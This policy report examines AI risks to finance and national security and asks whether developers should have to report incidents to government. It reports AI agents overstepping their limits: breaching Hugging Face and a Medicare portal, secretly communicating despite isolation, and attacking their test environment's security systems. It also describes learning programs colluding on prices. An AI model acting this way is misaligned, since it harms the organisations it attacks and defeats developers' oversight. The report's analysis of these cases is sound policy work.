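Unlike herding, collusion requires traders to coordinate so that they make more money than they could by competing. Human traders usually have to communicate to do this, which leaves evidence for investigators, but programs may not have to. *Ex Machina* describes a 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues in which simple learning programs, competing to sell a product, reliably learned to keep prices high without exchanging messages. A program can learn by trial and error that undercutting a rival brings a short gain followed by a costly price war.

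Hansen and Lee cite similar work on financial markets by Dou and colleagues (2025), whose simulated trading programs coordinated their trades and earned more than they would have under competition. *Ex Machina* cites a 2024 study by Fish and colleagues, which found that language models can also learn to collude when they set prices.

Collusion of this kind would probably cost other investors money without bringing down a bank. It could do wider damage if it made prices less accurate measures of what assets are worth. All these results come from simulations, and a real market has many other traders who could profit by disrupting the collusion. A regulator would also struggle to prove collusion from trading records alone, because programs that react to the same news can trade alike without coordinating.

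### One supplier, many banks

Financial firms rent computing power from a few cloud companies and increasingly use models from a few developers. In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the top three cloud companies accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, and the top three model companies accounted for 44% of the model providers. Bailey warned in August 2026 that dependence on a few powerful technology companies could undermine confidence across the whole system, according to The Straits Times.

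Suppose that Larkmoor, the invented developer, supplies a model that 60 banks use to screen payments for fraud. After an update one Friday morning, the model wrongly marks a third of genuine payments as suspicious. Bank staff can check only a small share of these by hand, so wages and house purchases are held up. Switching the screening off would let real fraud through. Some banks have a second model from another developer, but it runs in the same cloud company's data centre, which slows down as dozens of banks switch to it at once. By the afternoon, businesses are drawing on their credit lines because their customers' payments haven't arrived, even though no bank has lost money on a loan and no one has attacked any of the systems.

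Faulty updates have already caused trouble on this scale, though not with AI models. In July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. It did not cause a financial crisis, and CrowdStrike withdrew the update within hours, but many organisations had to repair their computers one by one. A fault that wrongly approved loans or payments might do more lasting damage than a crash, because nobody would notice it straight away.

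A government order can also cut off a supplier. The export-control directive of June 2026 made Anthropic disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more widely released version of Mythos. The government had fully lifted the controls by the end of the month. Any bank relying on either model to screen payments would have lost that screening as suddenly as in a technical outage. An agency with the power to stop a dangerous model would therefore need to know, before giving the order, which banks depend on that model.

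PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) describes October 2026 guidance from the international Financial Stability Board (FSB) that asks boards and senior managers to oversee AI across the whole company. The FSB warned that highly autonomous agents might act "outside intended boundaries" and disrupt connected systems. It withdrew its July advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents do not reason like humans and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways. It also said that banks that avoid AI may become worse at detecting cyber threats. But managing its own AI well won't show a bank that 59 others depend on the same model.

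In the United States, FSOC, the council of financial regulators, is best placed to see such connections, and it has an AI working group. Treasury staff presented the group's work to FSOC on 15 July 2026 and described four meetings with industry, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). The readout includes no findings, so it is unclear whether the group has mapped which banks share which suppliers. Warsh attended the meeting and told the Senate the same day about his attempts to get access to Mythos. Bank supervisors left agents out of their guidance throughout the year, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

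### The attorneys general's warning

In September 2026, the attorneys general of 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa wrote to congressional leaders, asking Congress to act and warning that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system, critical infrastructure, and national security". New York's Letitia James led the group, which included a Republican, according to *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026).

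The attorneys general relied heavily on the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials. They argued that the agents' actions would have been a crime if a human had taken them, according to Infobae's *Una coalición de fiscales estatales de EEUU pide al Congreso una regulación* (2026). They also blamed a common training method that rewards a model for reaching its goal, which can lead it to take risky actions to get there.

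The evidence supports the words "could soon". AI agents have broken into real companies, and a faulty update has disrupted banks, but neither has yet set off a financial crisis. The evidence that today's language models could sell together or collude when trading comes from experiments and simulations, not from the breach. The attorneys general have a stronger case on cyberattacks, because stolen credentials could also get an agent into a bank.

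They asked for federal oversight of safety testing, run by specialists to uniform standards. They also wanted the government to publish what it learns from investigating incidents, so that other companies can fix the same faults. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026), they argued that states should be able to enforce the federal law and that it should not displace state rules. Published findings could have helped the smaller banks that were not at the April meeting, although the government would have to withhold details of any flaw until suppliers had fixed it.

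## Which national security dangers can developers see before the government does?

A developer starts testing a model for dangerous abilities during training and keeps records of what the model does inside the company. How much the developer can see, and how early, varies among five dangers.

| Danger | What the developer can observe | When | What an outsider would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on critical infrastructure | How often the model breaks into test networks, and which software flaws it finds | During training, often weeks before release | Results with the safeguards switched off, and flaws that nobody has repaired yet |
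| Help with biological or chemical weapons | How well the model does on expert tasks, and what users ask it | Before release for tests, afterwards for users | Detailed test results, and suspicious requests that the model refused |
| Theft of model weights | Unusual logins and large transfers of data | Possibly months after the theft, or never | Nearly everything, unless the thief uses the model openly |
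| Models acting outside their authorised scope | A log of the model's actions | At once if someone is watching, otherwise in a later review | Whose model it was, and near misses that harmed nobody |
| AI that speeds up AI research | How much of the research models do, and how quickly new versions improve | Continuously | Models that only the developer's staff use |

### Attacks on critical infrastructure

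Critical infrastructure means services such as power, water, hospitals and banks. An attacker could exploit software that banks share. The best public evidence on AI attacks comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models on simulated computer networks. One of these networks, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would require 20 hours of a person's time. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The network had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it could successfully attack a well-defended network.

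In May AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a test focused on the computers that control industrial machinery, in 3 of 10. The April version had never finished Cooling Tower. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that a model's abilities can jump without a new release. The developer can test every version, but a government that had tested only the April one would have underestimated the model.

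AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

AISI spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Zero Energy imitates a company doing sensitive research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences, and AISI did not plant a way in. On 1 December AISI announced that two OpenAI models had taken control of the research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6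 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical success took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The test was still easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, as it notes in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The network had automatic protection but no security staff, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The NCSC warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their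 own.

OpenAI had already given its own verdict on GPT-6 Astra three months earlier. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, classifies a model as Critical in cyber security if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
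- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level, and it said so publicly the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a test of attacking known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

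OpenAI said it was reporting those two flaws to the people who maintain the software. Almost nobody else can know what to protect until they issue a fix. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with extra safeguards. In tests designed to trick the model into helping with forbidden hacking, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results itself, although AISI's later findings make it unlikely that the company exaggerated.

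### Help with biological or chemical weapons

Anthropic sorts its models by the kind of weapon they could help make. A CB-1 model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and Anthropic's assessment depends on whether a model can replace expert researchers or speed up their work considerably.

In June 2026 Anthropic placed Mythos 5 at CB-1 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July Anthropic again chose CB-1 for Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, and later released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections.

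These are judgements about uncertain evidence, and outsiders see only part of it. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of the decision on the later Mythos 5.1, calls for independent risk assessments and more tests with human participants. MCNAIR knew of no new automated CB-2 test since May, so Anthropic may have been judging newer models partly with tests designed for older ones.

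The best direct evidence on novices is more reassuring. In summer 2025 the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models for tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The main measure was completion of the core set of tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group achieved. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

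Those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also tested beginners using models from mid-2025, whereas Anthropic's warning about Mythos 5 concerned well-resourced attackers. The trial is good evidence that those models did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence about what a trained team could do with a model from 2026.

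### Theft of model weights

A hostile state that stole a model's weights could try to train away the model's refusals and end up with something close to the unsafeguarded Mythos 5 that worried Anthropic. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the research institute RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the data centre.

The developer has the login records and can see when someone moves an unusually large file. But a skilled thief would try to avoid leaving such traces and might have help from an employee. An intelligence agency that intercepts the thief's messages could learn of the theft before the developer does, so the government and developers need to share information about this danger with each other.

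A break-in at OpenAI shows how a company may decide that the government does not need to know about a security breach. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, because it believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. OpenAI may have been right, but the FBI was better placed to determine whether the hacker had such ties.

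### Models acting outside their authorised scope

In the test that led to the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, OpenAI had switched off its models' usual safeguards because it expected a sealed environment to contain them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. The main dates are:

- **26 May.** By this date, OpenAI models in testing had reached the open internet, and an internal team noticed.
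- **11 to 13 July.** OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, according to the company's technical report.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face disclosed the breach and blamed an outside AI agent, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI AI Hacked Hugging Face In Hours, Attack Could've Taken Humans Weeks* reports.
- **20 July.** OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.
- **21 July.** OpenAI said so publicly, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). It also said that it had informed law enforcement and other authorities.
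- **26 August.** OpenAI published a fuller account.

The victim therefore knew about the breach before the developer did. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it told the public within about a day. The better opportunity to warn the government came in May, when nobody outside OpenAI had any reason to look for a problem. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) quotes the company's admission that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". A report in May might have led an official to ask why the tests were continuing, but OpenAI's own staff had the same information and did not prevent the breach.

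In the second case, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, on 18 June US time (early on 19 June in Australia). According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI found out only because it reviewed its models' past behaviour after the Hugging Face breach. Documents released by the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out by date, show how long each step took.

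| Period in 2026 | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Apparently nobody, though OpenAI had the records |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI's security team |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | OpenAI and, from 11 September, staff at the agency that runs Medicare |

OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August and may have known a little earlier. It emailed its warning to an address for public tip-offs, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The agency's staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, but the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear about it until nine days after the email.

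A legal deadline for reporting would have shortened only the 29 days. To shorten the 54 days, OpenAI would have needed to monitor its agents more closely while they ran, because its later review had to cover billions of runs. The government caused the last nine days of delay. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for taking so long, but Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted investigators to find out why government systems had missed the breach.

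OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". The case is still worrying because the agent was doing ordinary research, whereas the models that attacked Hugging Face had instructions to hack.

Developers can also test for this behaviour before release. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model that behaves well in one kind of test may not do so in every task users give it.

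### AI that speeds up AI research

If models take over much of the work of designing and training their successors, the other four dangers could grow faster than officials can prepare for them. A developer could also use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. The government could then base its plans on models the company had already surpassed.

A developer can see from its own staff's work how much of its research AI is doing. It knows how many experiments its models run, how often researchers have to correct them, and whether each new version arrives sooner than the last. Outsiders, who mostly see finished products, can measure how much better a new model is but cannot easily tell whether the improvement came from research by AI systems, research by people or more computing power.

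Anthropic judged in July that Opus 5 was "not close to substituting for" its research scientists and engineers, and that it did not cross the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration. OpenAI expressed more concern on 18 August, saying in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that rapid progress in its internal research had made better monitoring and containment more urgent. These statements are compatible, because research can speed up a good deal before AI replaces the researchers. But both companies were assessing themselves, so the public evidence on AI speeding up research is weaker than the evidence on hacking, where AISI has run its own tests.

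### Does this justify a duty to report?

The argument for a duty to report rests on four premises:

1. The dangers are serious.
2. The developer knows about them first.
3. The developer may not tell the government in time.
4. The government could do something useful if it knew.

There is strong evidence that AI hacking is a serious danger. A government body has found the capability in its own tests, and AI agents have broken into real organisations, although they did limited damage. An attacker would still have to get past a model's safeguards and a target's security staff, both of which were missing from the Zero Energy test. A biological attack could kill far more people, but how much today's models would help is much less certain. That uncertainty is a reason to want developers' test results, but a weaker reason to ban a model, because a ban is a much greater burden than a report.

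Developers are usually the first to know what a new model can do. They are less often the first to know about incidents. Hugging Face, for example, found the breach of its systems before OpenAI knew who was responsible. A developer can also hold evidence without understanding it. OpenAI had the Medicare records for 54 days before its staff documented the breach. If the law required companies to report only what they knew, a company could reduce its duties by not looking. A reporting duty would therefore work better alongside a duty to monitor.

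**Might the developer stay silent?** Some developers have told officials promptly. Anthropic discussed Mythos with US officials before releasing it, and OpenAI announced its concern about Astra a day after forming that concern. Companies have good reasons to report dangers, since governments are customers as well as regulators, and a danger could look much worse later if the company had concealed it. But OpenAI waited 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare case, and apparently never told the FBI about the 2023 hacker. We can't tell from these few cases how common silence is, because the public learns about a concealed incident only when someone reveals it.

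Critics can point out that officials lack the staff to use the reports they receive, because the Commerce Department's testing centre has a small budget and Homeland Security's cyber agency has faced cuts. Australia's experience adds to the doubt about whether the government could act. A genuine warning there spent more than a day in an inbox and more than a week inside one agency.

The shortage matters more for some reports than for others. If a developer finds a flaw in software that runs water plants, the agency mainly has to make sure the supplier and the plants' operators hear about it. Judging whether a model could help a trained team design a new weapon requires one of the few biologists who have security clearance and can do that work. An agency would also need specialists to tell whether a developer's research was really accelerating.

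Britain's response to the Zero Energy results shows what a government with enough expertise can do. Alongside AISI's findings, the NCSC advised organisations to repair flaws within hours, disconnect systems they could not monitor, and treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It also told them that it expects models whose weights anyone can download to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, because such models trail the best ones by four to six months. AISI's tests during 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months. A shorter gap gives the government less time to prepare after an early report.

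Congress could pay for more staff when it creates a reporting duty, or start with the reports that need the least analysis. Without enough money, the duty could create a new danger, because the agency would hold reports of unpatched software flaws and weapons test results that foreign spies would want to steal, and it would need skilled people to protect them.

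## What must AI developers already report?

The federal government has required AI developers to report to it once before, under Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to require information from companies training the most capable models. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Since then, apart from general duties to report cyberattacks, American developers' reporting duties have come from the states. California's law is in force, and New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

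### The first federal duty

Biden had no AI statute to rely on, so he used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. One section lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can meet the country's defence needs. The Act's definition of national defence also includes homeland security and help for critical infrastructure.

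The order covered "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Officials could not tell from outside which models met this definition, so the order used computing power as a proxy. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequences (Federal Register, 2023).

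Anyone who owned a computing cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report its existence, location and total computing power. At that speed, a cluster takes about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations, and at 40% of that speed, about a month. Commerce could therefore learn that a company owned a cluster capable of training a covered model before the company had trained one.

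Developers had to give Commerce information about:

- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected those
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done about the problems they found.

Until the government published guidance on testing, developers had to include the results of any tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. But this part of the order did not require companies to run these tests, so a developer that had never tested its model for help with biological weapons had no results on that risk to report.

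The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules that would have required American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Without such a rule, a developer abroad could rent American computers to train one without the US government knowing.

### The 2024 proposal and what companies filed

Commerce gave the job to its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls. The bureau sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. That September, the bureau's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register, proposed replacing this single survey with regular reports.

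Under the proposal, a company would email the bureau every three months about any covered training run or cluster, including those it planned for the next six months. The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would then have 14 days to fill any gaps in its answers and 7 days to clarify anything unclear. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm each quarter that it had stopped, for seven more quarters.

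The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. If there were 15, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly two months of one employee's time, which is a small burden for a company that can pay for 10^26 operations.

The proposal's timetable was much better suited to surveying an industry than to warning of a danger. If Larkmoor, the invented developer, sent its quarterly notice on 15 April and its model broke into the copy of a regional bank's network five days later, the next notice would not be due until 15 July. Even if the bureau sent its questions that same day, Larkmoor would have until 14 August to describe the test, almost four months after it happened. The proposal set no shorter deadline for emergencies.

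Some companies evidently answered the survey, because the bureau wrote that it had used the survey to collect the information the order required. The bureau did not publish how many companies answered or what they said. The Defense Production Act bars officials from disclosing such answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence. This secrecy probably made companies more willing to be frank, but because of it, outsiders cannot judge whether the first federal reporting duty did any good.

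Section 4.2 drew its authority from a Cold War law on defence production, and critics doubted that this law could support such a broad order. A Mercatus Center paper pointed out that worries about algorithmic discrimination and job losses had partly motivated the order. This objection is weaker against section 4.2 than against the order as a whole, since tests for biological weapons and hacking clearly relate to defence. Commerce also argued that manufacturers of military equipment were already using AI, so the government needed to know whether models were reliable and secure enough to use in aircraft and missile launchers.

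A permanent duty to report every quarter was harder to justify as a study of industry. Commerce called it an "ongoing assessment", but it resembled regulation of a sector that Congress had not regulated. No court had settled the question and Commerce had not finalized its rule when Trump revoked the order with one of his own on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives the title of the revoking order as "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions".

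### Voluntary agreements

Voluntary arrangements have filled part of the gap. In August 2024 the Commerce Department institute that later became CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release. This access lets government testers find dangers that a company has missed. But the agreements are not a reporting duty, because a company can leave the programme without breaking the law and a developer that has not signed has no obligations to CAISI. A June 2026 executive order also relies on voluntary cooperation, and the Congressional Research Service says it stops short of formal licensing.

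The White House accord of September 2026 leaves a similar gap. If Larkmoor had signed it and its external auditor had found that staff had hidden the test on the bank's network, the accord's milestones alone would not have required anyone to tell Commerce or the bank's regulators. The accord could still make a later reporting duty more useful, because a company with an outside auditor would find it harder to give the government a false account.

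### What the three states require

California enacted the first of the three state laws, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, amended to adopt California's main definitions, on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, the first of the three to require independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes.

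All three laws kept Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations, but they also count the computing power that a developer uses to refine an existing model. Their main reporting duty concerns critical safety incidents. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without permission, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
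2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

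The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (Assembly version of the amendment) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (engrossed version) list the same four incidents. The three laws differ mainly in how fast a developer must report and to whom.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
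| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Events | The four critical safety incidents | The same four | The same four |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that it happened | 72 hours after having good reason to believe that it happened |
| Deadline if lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority |
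| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First annual summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

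When the reporting period starts may matter as much as how long it lasts. In California, it starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company could investigate for weeks before accepting that one has occurred. In New York and Illinois, it starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This makes it riskier for a company to delay its conclusions, though a prosecutor would still have to show what its staff knew and when.

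OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach 29 days before it told Australia. If the three laws had been in force and had covered the breach, OpenAI would have had to report it to New York and Illinois by about 15 August and to California by 27 August.

A report can be very short. In all three states, the reporting form must cover the date, why the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved a model the developer was using internally. A developer that learns more can amend its report later. Short forms suit a 72-hour deadline, but an agency that wants logs or test results will have to ask for them.

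Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also send the state summaries of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, which the developer chooses in California but the state must agree to in New York. No other requirement in the three laws comes as close to letting officials see what a company is doing with a model it has not released.

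Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they release a new model. They can publish on the day of release, so a bank or water company may get no warning. From 2028, Illinois will require an independent auditor to check whether a large developer has met its safety and transparency duties. The developer will have to publish a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days.

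New York has made the most visible administrative preparations. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, large developers must register through a state portal by 1 January 2027, and a research centre at Binghamton University, funded with $55 million, will help the state review their safety frameworks. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. Large developers will share the cost of running the new office, which should protect it from the funding shortage that limits CAISI.

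The penalties are small relative to these companies' revenue. A $1 million fine equals about 18 hours of revenue for a developer earning $500 million a year. New York's law requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but its penalty clause mentions only large ones, so a smaller company might break the law without facing a fine. The Illinois amounts come from a summary by Carahsoft, a technology reseller, which adds that only the attorney general can enforce them.

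### What these laws would miss

The four definitions leave out several of the dangers that justify reporting. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until someone had been killed or injured. By then the thief might have had the model for months. A federal agency would probably want to hear about the theft itself, so that it could look for the thief and warn other developers.

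The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 would also be a doubtful case. It involved a cyberattack without human direction, but nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. The best argument for reporting it would be that the agents had deceived their developer. They were supposed to stay isolated from one another but discovered an unintended way to communicate, according to *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026). However, using a hidden channel is not clearly deception, and OpenAI could also dispute whether the agents' behaviour showed a higher catastrophic risk.

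Financial disruption falls even further outside the definitions. Larkmoor would not have to send the states an incident report about the faulty update to its fraud-screening model, however large the losses, because the model had not attacked anyone or escaped anyone's control. The New York text also excludes falls in share value from property damage. If an AI agent hacked a stock exchange without human direction and shares lost $100 billion in value, that loss alone would not meet the $1 billion threshold.

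These limits exist partly because a law that required a report after every faulty update would overwhelm a small office with trivial cases. Share prices also fall for many reasons, so a fall may not indicate a dangerous incident. California's legislators also wanted to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier. But under these limits, companies will rarely have to report anything. A year with no reports in California would be weak evidence that nothing dangerous had happened there, because even the theft of a model might not have to be reported.

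### Who else can see a report

California and Illinois may share the incident reports they receive, but neither has to, even when a report concerns a national danger. California's attorney general and emergency office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Illinois allows sharing with a similar list of recipients. Neither list clearly includes other states' governments.

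New York's office has more freedom because it may send both incident reports and the summaries about internal use to "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include other states and federal agencies. Narayan proposes that New York share reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use, which would not require a new law. Sharing the summaries would be particularly useful, since a danger inside a company may exist long before there is an incident to report.

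New York has another advantage for financial stability because its new office belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. If Larkmoor reported there that its model could enter a payment system, the supervisors of some of the exposed banks would be in the same department. In Washington, Commerce staff would first have to contact the bank regulators.

Sharing incident reports also creates risks, because each copy gives hackers another office to attack. New York therefore lets its officials consider trade secrets, cyber security and national security before they share a report, and Illinois tells its officials to strongly consider such risks. All three states exempt the reports from their public-records laws, which keeps Larkmoor's description of the bank's weak point from journalists and criminals.

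The European Union has already received a kind of report that American state laws might not require. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. An accompanying voluntary code of practice sets deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms, with five days for the theft of model weights. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. This does not prove that the law required the report, because OpenAI was also telling the public and may have informed regulators voluntarily. The Act lets EU regulators share confidential information with foreign authorities under certain agreements, so American officials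 could in principle learn about an American company's model from them.

### One national rule or a federal minimum?

If Congress creates a federal reporting duty, it will have to decide whether that duty replaces the state laws (full pre-emption) or sets a federal minimum, often called a floor, that lets states keep or adopt stricter rules.

Suppose Congress gave developers seven days to report an incident. If a single national rule replaced state rules, Larkmoor would file one report within seven days. If the federal rule only set a minimum standard, it would replace California's 15-day deadline, but New York and Illinois could keep their stricter 72-hour deadlines. Larkmoor would then, in practice, prepare every report within 72 hours.

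The Trump administration has argued for replacing the patchwork of state laws with one national rule. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold federal money from states with burdensome ones. Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety* notes that the order does not have the pre-emptive force of an act of Congress. The state laws therefore stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

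Reporting incidents under the different state laws is not yet very burdensome. The three states use the same threshold and the same four types of incident, so a developer that reports to every office within 72 hours would meet all of the normal deadlines. New York and Illinois can also accept compliance with a federal duty instead, if it is at least about as strict as their own. A seven-day federal deadline would probably not be strict enough. If New York accepted the federal duty, it would require only a copy of the federal report. The burden could grow if more states pass laws with their own definitions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, though it finds that they share the same core.

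Security is a better argument for a single national rule. A federal agency could keep the most dangerous details on a classified network and consult intelligence agencies about them, which few state offices could do. California has accepted part of the case for uniformity, because SB 53 overrides rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models that the state's cities and counties have adopted since the start of 2025.

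The best argument for a federal floor is that the federal reporting duty ended the day Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. A statute would be harder to undo, but an administration that disliked it could still leave the agency without staff or decline to punish companies that ignored it. With a floor, states could continue to receive reports and impose fines. They could also correct a weak definition sooner than Congress could, for example by requiring developers to report every theft of model weights.

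The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on oversight of frontier models, has moved between these positions. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft in June 2026 that would have pre-empted state rules for three years. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill they then introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers covering risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

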